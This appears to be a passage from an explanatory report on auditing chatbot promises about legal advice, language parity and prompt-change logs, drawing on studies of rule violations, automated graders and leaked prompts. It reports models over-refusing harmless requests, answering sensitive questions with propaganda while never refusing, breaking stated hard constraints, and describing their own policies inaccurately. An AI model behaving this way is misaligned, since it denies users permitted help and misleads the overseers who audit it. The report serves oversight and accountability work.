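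Rhodes and Singer focused on clauses worded as hard constraints. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints on 58 of 160 prompts, or 36.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of Anthropic's on 88 prompts, and a Claude Sonnet model broke them on 3 of 87. Part of the difference comes from the documents, since the same two Claude models broke about 19% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's specification. On a matched set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 31.7%, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. The method probably overstates violations somewhat, because the extracted rules often lost their qualifications and the researchers left out many rules about dangerous content, which leading models usually obey.

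These tests give three different figures for how often GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules. It failed 28% of Guo and Wolfe's everyday prompts and 36% of Rhodes and Singer's prompts on hard constraints. It failed 71% of Rhodes and Singer's rules, if failing any prompt for a rule counts as failing that rule. Each figure is fair for what it measures, so a deployer that promises "at least 90% compliance" without naming the denominator can choose one later.

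An auditor could also try to get a system's rules by asking the model itself. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request, then tested them in fresh conversations, for 47,496 observations. Behaviour matched the stated rules 80% of the time for o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama-3.3-70B. The best performer also failed to state a testable rule for 29% of the categories. Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and described it as external to the four models, although it was one of them. Even with that flaw, such wide gaps between stated rules and behaviour are a good reason not to accept a chatbot's own account of what it refuses. If the assistant tells a resident that it doesn't give legal advice, an auditor learns very little about whether it does.

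### Systems that answer and still withhold

An audit that counts only refusals can miss models that control content by answering with propaganda. Frank asked nine open-weight models 16 questions in Chinese about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, and had an AI judge rate each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (government propaganda). Within Alibaba's Qwen family, the refusal rate was 6.2% for a 2024 model, 25% for a 2025 model and zero for two 2026 models. Over the same period, the average rating of the answers rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00.

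With 16 prompts, a 6.2% refusal rate is one refusal, and Frank calls the trend suggestive. Two answers from one 2026 model were short scripted lines that the AI judge also tagged as resembling refusals. The ratings are also uncertain, for reasons given below. But the audit problem doesn't depend on the trend, because one system that can refuse nothing and still steer is enough to create it.

A housing chatbot could do something similar without anyone intending it. It might answer every question about challenging a decision, giving it an over-refusal rate of zero, but always stress how long appeals take and how seldom they succeed. The test therefore has to require that replies to permitted questions include specific information, such as the right to appeal, the deadline and where to get help, so that an evasive answer fails even though it isn't a refusal.

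### Checking the grader

Reading thousands of replies takes a lot of time, so most of these studies use an automated grader, an AI model that scores another system's answers. Graders make mistakes, and simple rules produce odd ones. Mittal's first-stage classifier counted any reply under 30 characters as a refusal, so it would count "No, don't sign it." as a refusal to give legal advice, even though that reply is legal advice.

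AI graders can also be biased in one direction. Frank had a person and three AI models classify the same 96 answers on politically sensitive subjects. The person judged 16% of them evasive in the way Chinese state censorship requires. Two of the AI models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 32% and 45% that way. Gemini flagged 43 answers, and the person agreed on 14. Most of the others were incomplete or vague without being evasive. Gemini also produced the propaganda ratings, so those may be too high.

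A model's score depends on the grader. Rhodes and Singer had two more AI models regrade some of their stored replies. The order of the tested models stayed almost the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. A buyer comparing products can tolerate this variation because the ranking barely changes, but a city that has promised to stay under a fixed limit cannot, because the score itself determines whether it kept its promise.

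The remedy is to measure the grader's errors against human labels and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. The flags come from two places, real violations that it catches and acceptable replies that it flags by mistake:

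observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 6% of the chatbot's replies as legal advice, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 34 would be real violations, and the grader would flag about 31 of them. It would also flag about 29 of the 966 acceptable replies. Almost half of its flags would therefore be false alarms, despite its 97% specificity.

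Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, which makes the corrected figure less certain. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the city tested 1,000 replies and estimated the grader's accuracy from 100 violations and 200 acceptable replies, the 95% interval around that 3.4% would run from zero to about 6.4%. With 2,000 acceptable replies instead of 200, it would run from about 1.7% to 5.6%. When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated false-alarm rate, so having people label more acceptable replies narrows the interval most. The labeled sample doesn't need to contain violations and acceptable replies in their natural proportions, because the method estimates each error rate separately.

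The formula can give a negative rate when violations are very rare. For example, a grader with a specificity of 0.97 flags 3% of acceptable replies, so if it flags only 2% of all replies, the corrected rate is below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to AI-written reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. If the city's rate were set to zero this way, there could still be violations too rare to distinguish from the grader's mistakes.

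The corrected estimate is less precise when the grader is weak. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a grader that does no better than chance, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an older result that the estimate's variance grows with the inverse square of that denominator. The paper also warns against reusing one set of human labels for several systems, because a grader may be more accurate on one system's replies than on another's. The city should therefore have people label its own chatbot's replies, even if the vendor offers accuracy figures for the grader.

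When violations are rare, a simpler option is to have an expert check every flagged reply. If the grader flags 60 replies out of 1,000, a housing lawyer can read all 60 in an afternoon and discard the false alarms. The auditor then needs the grader's sensitivity only to estimate how many violations the grader missed.

### Rules that no reply can satisfy

Good graders and large samples don't help if the policy is badly worded. Ahmed and colleagues found that most models scored poorly on an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm. The rule told the assistant to admit its lack of expertise and offer only generic advice. In one case, the judges applied the rule as written and marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life.

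Rules can also contradict each other. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) split the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and used an AI model to look for pairs that no reply could satisfy at once. A pair counted only if both rules had the same rank, a concrete situation triggered both, and nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. The model found 13 candidate pairs, and two human reviewers confirmed five.

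In one of the five cases, a developer's program requests only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the assistant to follow such instructions without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another case, local law requires the assistant to omit something and forbids it to mention the omission. The Model Spec requires the assistant to obey local law, but also to disclose whatever it leaves out for legal reasons.

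Where rules conflict, every possible reply breaks one of them, so an auditor could reach either verdict by choosing which rule to apply. The third verdict, "undecidable", doesn't fit either, because no record is missing. The claim has no usable criterion until the deployer decides which rule takes priority. The document has five such conflicts among its 405 rules, so most of it is still usable. An auditor can set aside the situations these conflicts affect, provided the report lists them.

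A housing office could easily write a system prompt with conflicting instructions. The prompt might forbid individual legal advice but also tell the chatbot to explain how the benefit rules apply to a tenant's case. Both instructions apply when a tenant asks whether a new job ends their entitlement. The office has to specify in its policy how the chatbot should handle that question before anyone tests it.

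### The legal-advice promise, rewritten

A version of the promise that an auditor could test in March 2026 might look like this:

- Policy and version: policy L-2, version 1. The assistant must not tell a resident whether a notice, contract or decision in their own case is lawful, or which legal step they should take. It must still explain the general rules, apply the published benefit rules to the facts a resident gives, state appeal deadlines and name a free advice service. The policy includes 20 worked examples from either side of the line.
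- Actions and period: replies from the chatbot on the city's public web page, under one fixed configuration, to test requests sent from 1 to 31 March 2026. The set has 600 forbidden and 600 permitted requests, each based on a different situation, and half of each group are borderline. The auditor sends every request three times.
- Obtainable records with named writers: the auditor's own copies of the 3,600 replies, the labels that two housing lawyers give them independently, with a third lawyer to settle disagreements, and the city's record of the configuration in force.
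- Decision rule: a request fails if any of its three replies breaks the policy. The city claims that fewer than 2% of forbidden requests draw out legal advice, and that fewer than 5% of permitted requests meet a refusal or lack required information. Six or fewer failures among the forbidden requests and 20 or fewer among the permitted ones support the claim. At least 19 among the forbidden or at least 40 among the permitted contradict it. Any other result is undecidable, and the auditor needs more requests.

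The cut-offs allow for luck. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of passing either half of the test and at most a 5% chance of failing it. At a minute per reply, each lawyer needs about 60 hours, which is practical once or twice a year, so this test needs no automated grader. An automated grader would be useful for the month's real conversations, about 13,000 at 3,000 a week, if the correction were applied and the results were reported separately.

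The city should publish policy L-2 and its examples before the test begins, and keep the test requests secret until the test ends. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could lead developers to make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones, and a housing office that has just failed an audit has the same temptation. If the policy is dated, residents can see whether its definition of advice narrowed between tests.

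The new claim is weaker than the old promise, which a single piece of legal advice would have broken. A web page could give both the instruction and the test result: "We instruct the assistant not to advise you on your own legal case. When we tested it in March, it gave such advice in response to fewer than 2 in 100 requests."

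## Promises of equal treatment across languages: evidence from matched comparisons

The housing office also promises, "We serve English, Spanish and Vietnamese speakers equally." To check this, an auditor needs a parity analysis, which compares the same measured behaviour across languages or groups. Testing the chatbot in one language isn't enough, because the promise is about how the languages compare. The office first has to decide which behaviour should be equal, because some kinds of equality rule out others.

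### What "equally" could mean

Equal refusal rates are the easiest to measure, but answers can still be unequal when refusal rates match. The two newest Qwen models that Frank tested refused none of the sensitive questions but still gave slanted answers. Equal accuracy is closer to what tenants need, but it can conflict with equal escalation. If the chatbot makes more mistakes in Vietnamese, the office could protect Vietnamese-speaking tenants by passing more of their conversations to caseworkers. Requiring the same escalation rate in every language would leave them with more wrong answers.

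In *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic labelled the values its models expressed in 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, even after Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality. Anthropic isn't sure how much of this variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational norms. The measurement is also rough because, as The Decoder notes, a Claude model assigned the labels and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language bias in the labelling.

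Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere found similar norms when they tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi were indirect because a direct no would seem impolite. A housing office could accept indirect refusals as long as the tenant can still tell that the chatbot has declined and where to go instead.

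The correct answer can differ between languages when their speakers live under different laws. One prompt in the institutes' test involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The annotators judged the Cantonese replies by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so there was no copyright left to infringe. By contrast, the housing chatbot's users all live under the same city's rules, so a question in Spanish should get that city's appeal deadline, not one from Spain or Mexico.

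### Building a fair comparison

The auditor starts with matched prompts, which make the same request with the same facts in each language. Without matching, a gap between languages might only mean that, for example, Vietnamese speakers asked harder questions.

Translated prompts need to be checked. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, machine-translated 4,900 English prompts into Swahili, and native speakers found errors throughout. The software translated "mixed-race" word for word instead of using the Swahili term *chotara*, and made up a word for "Sikh". Zhang and colleagues used the prompts anyway. They argue that prompts close to English would make the replies in the two languages more alike, so their results understate the differences. That may be true of stiff phrasing, but a garbled prompt can also change a reply for reasons unrelated to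 how the model treats Swahili speakers.

Automatic checks help when there are many translations to review. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) scored translations of 199 prompts into five Indian languages with software that rates a translation against its source. The average for each language fell between 0.858 and 0.881 out of 1, and native speakers reviewed a small sample. Such a score can expose a bad batch, but the housing office needs native speakers who know housing to judge whether tenants use the Vietnamese term it chose for "eviction notice".

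A test translated from English, even perfectly, covers only what English speakers thought to ask. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles in English and Korean. On eight types of puzzle with matched versions, the 12 compared models' scores differed between the two languages by −2.7 to +5.0 percentage points, within a 10-point margin fixed in advance. On ciphers adapted to the Korean alphabet, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 74.3% in English to 5.7% in Korean, while GPT-5.5 lost less than two points. The two sets of ciphers are not translations of each other, so DeepSeek's gap isn't purely an effect of language, but a test made only of translations would have missed this weakness.

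The city therefore needs some questions written from scratch in each language, to cover what a translated list of English questions would miss. A Vietnamese tenant might ask why the benefit letter puts their family name last, or whether money they send to parents abroad affects their claim.

The grader also needs to be checked in each language, even if it scores well in English. Vij and colleagues found that an AI grader's labels differed from human labels on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. In the most common type of disagreement, the grader accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Zhang and colleagues tested their own grader on a separate set of social media posts, and its accuracy at recognising a source of stress fell from 90.3% in English to 82.3% in Swahili. Nobody had checked the translations of these posts, so translation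 errors may explain part of the drop.

Uneven grading can make a chatbot seem to treat two languages differently when it doesn't. Suppose the chatbot refuses 4% of permitted requests in both English and Vietnamese, and the grader catches 90% of refusals in both. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of good replies in English and 4% in Vietnamese, the measured over-refusal rates will be 4.6% and 7.4%. The city would then look for a fault in its chatbot, even though the grader caused the difference.

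### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Suppose the auditor draws 400 permitted requests in English and, independently, 400 in Vietnamese. The chatbot refuses 16 of the English requests (4%) and 28 of the Vietnamese ones (7%), a gap of 3 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 400 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 400) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, from about −0.2 to 6.2 points. It includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gap of 6 points. A press office might still announce that the test found no difference between the languages, and a smaller test would make that easier. With 40 requests per language and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −7 to 13 points, and the test could miss almost any real difference.

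*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of scoring translations, describes the usual test for equivalence. The researcher chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as equal treatment, and starts by assuming that the two conditions differ by at least that much. The researcher then tries to reject this assumption with two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the margin and the other to rule out an equally large gap in the opposite direction. With each test at the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

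In the example, the 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. If the city had set a margin of 5 points, the upper end would exceed it, so the test would not support parity. It would not contradict parity either, because much of the interval is below 5. The verdict would be "undecidable", and the auditor would need more requests.

How many more requests the auditor needs depends on the true gap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for planning such tests. The required sample grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin. If the chatbot's real refusal rates were 4% and 7%, the auditor would need about 1,600 requests per language for an 80% chance of showing parity within 5 percentage points. If the rates were 4% and 5%, about 330 per language would be enough.

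Matched requests can give a firmer answer from the same number of replies. Suppose the same 400 requests were sent in both languages, and the chatbot refused 12 of them in both. That leaves 4 refused only in English and 16 refused only in Vietnamese. The uncertainty now comes from those 20 mismatches, and the 90% interval narrows to between about 1.2 and 4.8 points, which supports parity within 5 points. The 95% interval, from 0.8 to 5.2, excludes zero, so the gap is also statistically significant. The two results are consistent because the chatbot refuses Vietnamese speakers more often, but by less than the city said it would tolerate.

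Matching requests across languages also shows which ones go wrong. In the institutes' test, the models were about as likely to fail in Cantonese and succeed in English as the reverse. The overall failure rates therefore looked alike, even though speakers of the two languages got different replies to the same questions.

The result of a matched comparison depends heavily on the margin, which is a judgement about how much inequality is acceptable. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the differences it treats as important were 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results at 3 and 7 points. A city needs to justify its margin by the effect on tenants. If Vietnamese speakers hold 300 conversations a week, a margin of 5 points allows up to 15 extra failures among them in that week, and a margin of 3 points allows up to nine.

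### What recent comparisons found

In 2023, Yong and colleagues showed that GPT-4's safeguards often failed in languages with little training data. Recent results only partly support the common assumption since then that English speakers get the safest model. Across the institutes' ten languages, the share of acceptable replies was usually a little lower outside English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English figure. The models did worst at resisting deliberate manipulation, with only about half of replies acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. These results come mostly from single runs of two fairly small models.

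Training can narrow such gaps. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found that teaching models to refuse in English alone did not make them safe in other European languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without reducing general performance. The remaining gaps may be small for stronger models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.11% of harmful requests in English, a lower rate than in six other languages, where it ranged from 99.61% to 99.87%.

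The pattern also depends on the model. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of harmful prompts and found that refusal rates differed by language for a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model, while GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the prompts in every version. Only 50 harmless requests were usable in all versions, too few to show whether the differences were specific to harmful content.

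Over-refusal matters more for a housing chatbot, and its rate can differ greatly between languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three open models on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) gave models instructions in four languages to translate material for criminal courts, which is legitimate public work but full of violent detail. *HealMed* (2026) counted outright refusals of medical questions in nine languages. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Anthropic and of Zhang and colleagues, whose harmless prompts asked models to complete sentences about social groups.

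| Source | Model | A lower refusal rate | A higher refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Olmo | Chinese 10.2% | Czech 47.9% |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Llama | Dutch 4.8% | Amharic 25.0% |
| *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment* | Llama | Italian 3.0% | French 11.9% |
| *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment* | GPT-OSS | Italian 5.6% | English 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Swahili 0% | English 3.4% |
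| *HealMed* | GPT-4o | English 0% | Zulu 2.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | English 0.37% | Arabic 1.09% |

Refusal rates can't be compared between studies because the requests differ so much. Even within a study, it is hard to predict which language will have the most refusals. Llama refused a quarter of harmless requests in Amharic, while Olmo refused only 6.5%. GPT-5.2 refused harmless prompts most often in English (169 of 4,900) and refused none in Swahili. A city can't rely on another model's results or assume that the language with the least training data will have the most refusals.

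The Opus figures also show how a margin can be too generous. Arabic speakers met a refusal almost three times as often as English speakers, yet the gap was only 0.72 points and would pass easily under a 5-point margin. When failures are this rare, the city should choose a much smaller margin or limit the ratio between the rates. (Anthropic omitted the error bars from its figures for individual languages, which makes the ratio hard to judge.)

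### Averages and user groups

Published results often omit scores for individual languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average accuracy of 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including French, Yoruba and Chichewa. The average would be the same if 41 languages scored 95.5% and the last scored 32.5%, though nothing suggests that this happened. The same document reports a single over-refusal rate for seven languages combined, 0.34% in Anthropic's chat product. If every over-refusal had been in one language, and each language had the same number of prompts, that language's rate would have been about 2.4%.

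An average over a chatbot's real conversations hides gaps between languages even more, because the most common language dominates it. Suppose 80% of the conversations are in English, 15% in Spanish and 5% in Vietnamese. If the over-refusal rate is 4% in English and Spanish but 20% in Vietnamese, the overall rate is 4.8%, which looks fine. The auditor should report each language separately and judge the promise by the largest gap.

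The same analysis works for comparisons between groups of users, such as older and younger tenants. The matched prompts differ only in the detail that identifies the group. The auditor also adds questions in each group's own words, checks the grader on each group's questions, and needs separate results for each group. In Zhang and colleagues' English prompts, GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of prompts about a "Black person", compared with 3.4% overall.

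Their results on stereotypes show that overall rates can be similar across languages even when the rates for a particular category differ. GPT-5.2 gave stereotyped completions to 43.4% of the English prompts and 44.8% of the Swahili ones. Zhang and colleagues call these rates statistically equivalent because the difference was not significant, which is the mistake described above. Their sample was nevertheless large enough to support parity within 5 percentage points, if each prompt counts as independent. But on prompts about race and ethnicity, the rate was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili.

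An auditor who searches 20 languages or groups for any significant gap will probably find one by chance, and has to correct for that. A claim that every gap is within the margin needs no such correction, because each comparison has to pass its own test. However, the city needs larger samples to support that claim, since a chance failure in one language is enough to prevent a "supported" verdict.

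### The language promise, rewritten

The housing office could restate its promise for March 2026 like this:

- Policy and version: policy E-1, version 1. Given the same facts, the assistant must provide the same information about the city's benefit rules in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. Tone may vary, but any refusal must be clear and name a free advice service. Escalation rates may also vary.
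- Actions and period: replies from the public chatbot, under one fixed configuration, to permitted requests that the auditor sends from 1 to 31 March 2026. The set has 1,000 matched requests in all three languages, plus 300 requests per language written by native speakers who advise tenants.
- Obtainable records with named writers: the auditor's copies of the 3,900 replies, the translators' signed checks, labels from two housing advisers fluent in each language, and the city's record of the configuration. Bilingual advisers also regrade 200 replies in each language to check that all the graders apply the same standard.
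- Decision rule: a reply fails if it refuses the request, or omits or misstates required information. Parity is supported if the 90% interval for each of the three gaps between languages lies within 3 points either way, and contradicted if any of those intervals lies wholly outside that range. Among the 300 locally written requests, each language must also have a failure rate below 10%. Up to 21 failures support this, and 40 or more contradict it. The whole claim is supported only if every part is, and one contradicted part contradicts it. Any other result is undecidable.

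The 10% limit stops the office from achieving equality by serving everyone badly. If about 6% of 1,000 matched requests had different outcomes in two languages, each interval would extend roughly 1.3 points on either side of the observed gap. An observed gap of up to 1.7 points would therefore pass.

If the chatbot does worse in Vietnamese, the office can pass more of those conversations to caseworkers while it fixes the chatbot, since the policy doesn't require equal escalation. If the claim is supported, the web page could read: "In March we asked the assistant 1,000 questions in each of three languages. The share it failed to answer properly differed by less than 3 in 100." The result applies only to the configuration the auditor tested. A new line in the system prompt could change the Vietnamese answers without changing the English ones, and residents would have no reason to suspect this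 unless the city told them the prompt had changed.

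## Promises to log prompt changes: evidence from version histories and outside observation

The housing office also promises, "We publish every change to the assistant's prompt." The test results for its promises about legal advice and languages depend on this one, because the office can replace the system prompt in minutes.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt change from April 2026. The company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

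A similar line could undo the housing office's language results. Written Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, so an answer that fits a 100-word limit in English may exceed it in Vietnamese, and the chatbot might leave out the appeal deadline to stay within the limit.

### What a log entry needs

A useful entry lets an outsider work out which instructions a particular resident's conversation ran under, and which earlier test results still apply. For the word limit, it might look like this:

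| Field | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Full prompt, version 15, with every difference from version 14 marked | Readers don't have to rely on the city's summary |
| Time | In force from 14:05 on 6 May 2026 | Matches a conversation to a version |
| Author | Edited by the web team, approved by the head of benefits | Exposes edits that nobody approved |
| Reason | Residents found answers too long | Readers can judge whether the edit fits its purpose |
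| Affected users | Everyone using the web chat, in all three languages | Shows whose test results are now in doubt |
| Tests rerun | 200 requests per language, with two new failures in Vietnamese | Separates current results from old ones |

Recording when each change was made and which users it affected matters most when several changes overlap. Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. Each affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. Two were not prompt changes. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and the other was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions. A log of prompt changes alone would have missed both, so the housing office should also log changes to its model version, search tool and filter.

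The office can't repeat its full tests after every edit, because the legal-advice test takes each lawyer about 60 hours. It could send 200 fixed requests to the old and new versions and have staff check the replies that differ in substance. If an edit broke 3% of replies to such requests, the chance of seeing no failure among 200 would be about 0.2%. The bigger danger is that the edit harms only kinds of requests that aren't among the 200, which is probably how Anthropic's first tests missed the problem. The entry should therefore name the tests that staff reran and mark older results as belonging to an earlier version.

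### What AI companies disclose about changes

The office's own log can't cover changes that the developer makes without telling anyone. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects users without corresponding public disclosure. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, a connection that lets other organisations' software use the model. Their 29 questions covered matters such as version names, change notes and links between safety tests and the models in service. Scores averaged 44.4% and ranged from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They also examined seven hosting services that run other companies' models, six of which met three of four criteria on a separate short list.

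Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. None gives outsiders a way to match the model that answers a request to its published evaluation. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, covers systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which of the dated versions in its API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced the results. A model's name can also stay the same when the model changes, which hides the change from users. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months.

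Linking a deployed model to the version tested is technically possible, at least for some models. Replicate, a hosting service, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so an evaluator can later check that the files are identical to the ones tested.

One person did the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not independently rescore the companies. Neither could see the prompts in use or how companies route requests between models. The scorecard therefore measures disclosure, and its 44.4% does not show how often silent updates happen, since a company with a low score might rarely change anything.

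*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) comes closer to counting changes. Its researchers sent hourly requests to 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Those suspected changes remain unconfirmed, but they give the housing office good reason to require a dated model version in its contract, and notice before the developer replaces it.

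### Published prompts and leaked ones

Few leading AI companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that Anthropic and xAI were publishing theirs in November 2025, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were not doing so for their leading systems. Anthropic had published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes to them, but its commitment did not cover the API.

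A company's published system prompt may contain only a small part of the model's instructions. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 leaked, reconstructed or official prompts from 62 vendors, including both official and leaked versions for five Claude models. The official versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Much of the extra text concerned tools, which took up 57% of the leaked versions and 17% of the official ones. Safety rules made up 35% of the official text but only 9% of the leaked text, so a reader of the official version would overestimate the share of the instructions devoted to safety.

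Most of the leaked files are unverified, and people may have altered or reconstructed them. For four of the five models, between 76% and 94% of the official text appeared word for word in the leaked file, which suggests those leaks are largely genuine. For the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 38%. The split between tools and safety is also approximate, because the software that sorted the text was right on only 35 of 48 sample passages. However, the programmer Simon Willison separately reported in 2025 that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and the Future of Life Institute cites his report.

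The housing office could mislead residents in the same way without intending to. If it published the 300 words that set the chatbot's tone but not the instructions for its search tool, residents wouldn't see a line limiting searches to the current year's benefit rules. A tenant disputing last year's payment could get the wrong answer because of that line. The office therefore has to define "prompt" in its promise to include tool descriptions and example answers.

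Leaked prompts are a poor substitute for a log of changes. Patsakis and colleagues compared successive versions of Claude's prompts and found that an average of 1,319 words changed per release in the official series for Sonnet models, versus 15,049 in a leaked series of Claude prompts. They attribute much of the instability in the leaked series to the leak record and warn against treating it as a history of what Anthropic changed.

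### Grok and the promise to publish every change

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X without citing sources. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in part in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), that someone had altered the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It was the second such episode that year. In February Grok had briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation, which an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee's unapproved edit.

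xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It said the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to IT-Online. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Two months later Grok produced antisemitic replies. In its explanation, xAI quoted a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison checked the published history and found that it had never contained this text. He blamed xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand and urged the company to automate it. xAI did publish another correction that month. Because Grok had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, the company posted a new instruction to rely on independent analysis (Willison, 2025).

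In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had updated other repositories that month but had last updated its prompt repository on 18 November 2025. xAI had released new models since then, including Grok 4.6 in August 2026, which is listed among the announcements on its *Grok Voice 3.0* page. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products.

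xAI broke its promise to publish every prompt change in July 2025, when it attributed the replies to a prompt it had not published. For the months after November 2025, the verdict is "undecidable". xAI probably changed Grok's prompts when it released new models, but the only public record is a list that xAI writes.

The May incident also shows why the log shouldn't depend on staff writing entries by hand, since someone who changes a prompt without permission is unlikely to record the change. At the housing office, the software that deploys a new prompt should publish the log entry automatically and block any version that lacks an approval.

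### Reasons for keeping prompts secret

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of research and policy on system prompts, lists the usual reasons for deployers not to publish everything: protecting business information, making attacks harder and preserving safety rules. Protecting business information is a weak reason for a city office applying public benefit rules. Making attacks harder is a reason with some merit, because an attacker who knows the exact wording of a rule can look for ways around it.

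But hundreds of prompts have leaked, which suggests that secrecy often fails, although nobody knows how many others have stayed secret. If a deployer relies on concealment, attackers may be able to read a prompt that is hidden from its users. The housing office could still withhold a few passages, such as those listing the signs that make it refer a conversation to fraud investigators, and publish the rest.

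Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *AISPA* that independent auditors read a product's prompts in confidence before launch and that the public be able to see whether it earned a certificate. In their trial, an AI model picked out instructions that seemed to protect users or work against them, trained annotators checked its choices, and three experts made the final decisions, counting an instruction as problematic only if all three agreed. Of 88 commercial products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction, such as never to admit to being an AI.

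Lin and colleagues used leaked prompts, so the trial didn't test confidential access, and the figure of 34 may not be representative. They found no second copy of the prompt to compare for 38 of the products. The paper's counts also differ, with 3,249 instructions in the abstract and 2,420 entries in the results. A certificate issued before launch covers only the version the auditor read, which is the larger weakness for a promise about changes. Residents need some way to tell whether that version is still in use.

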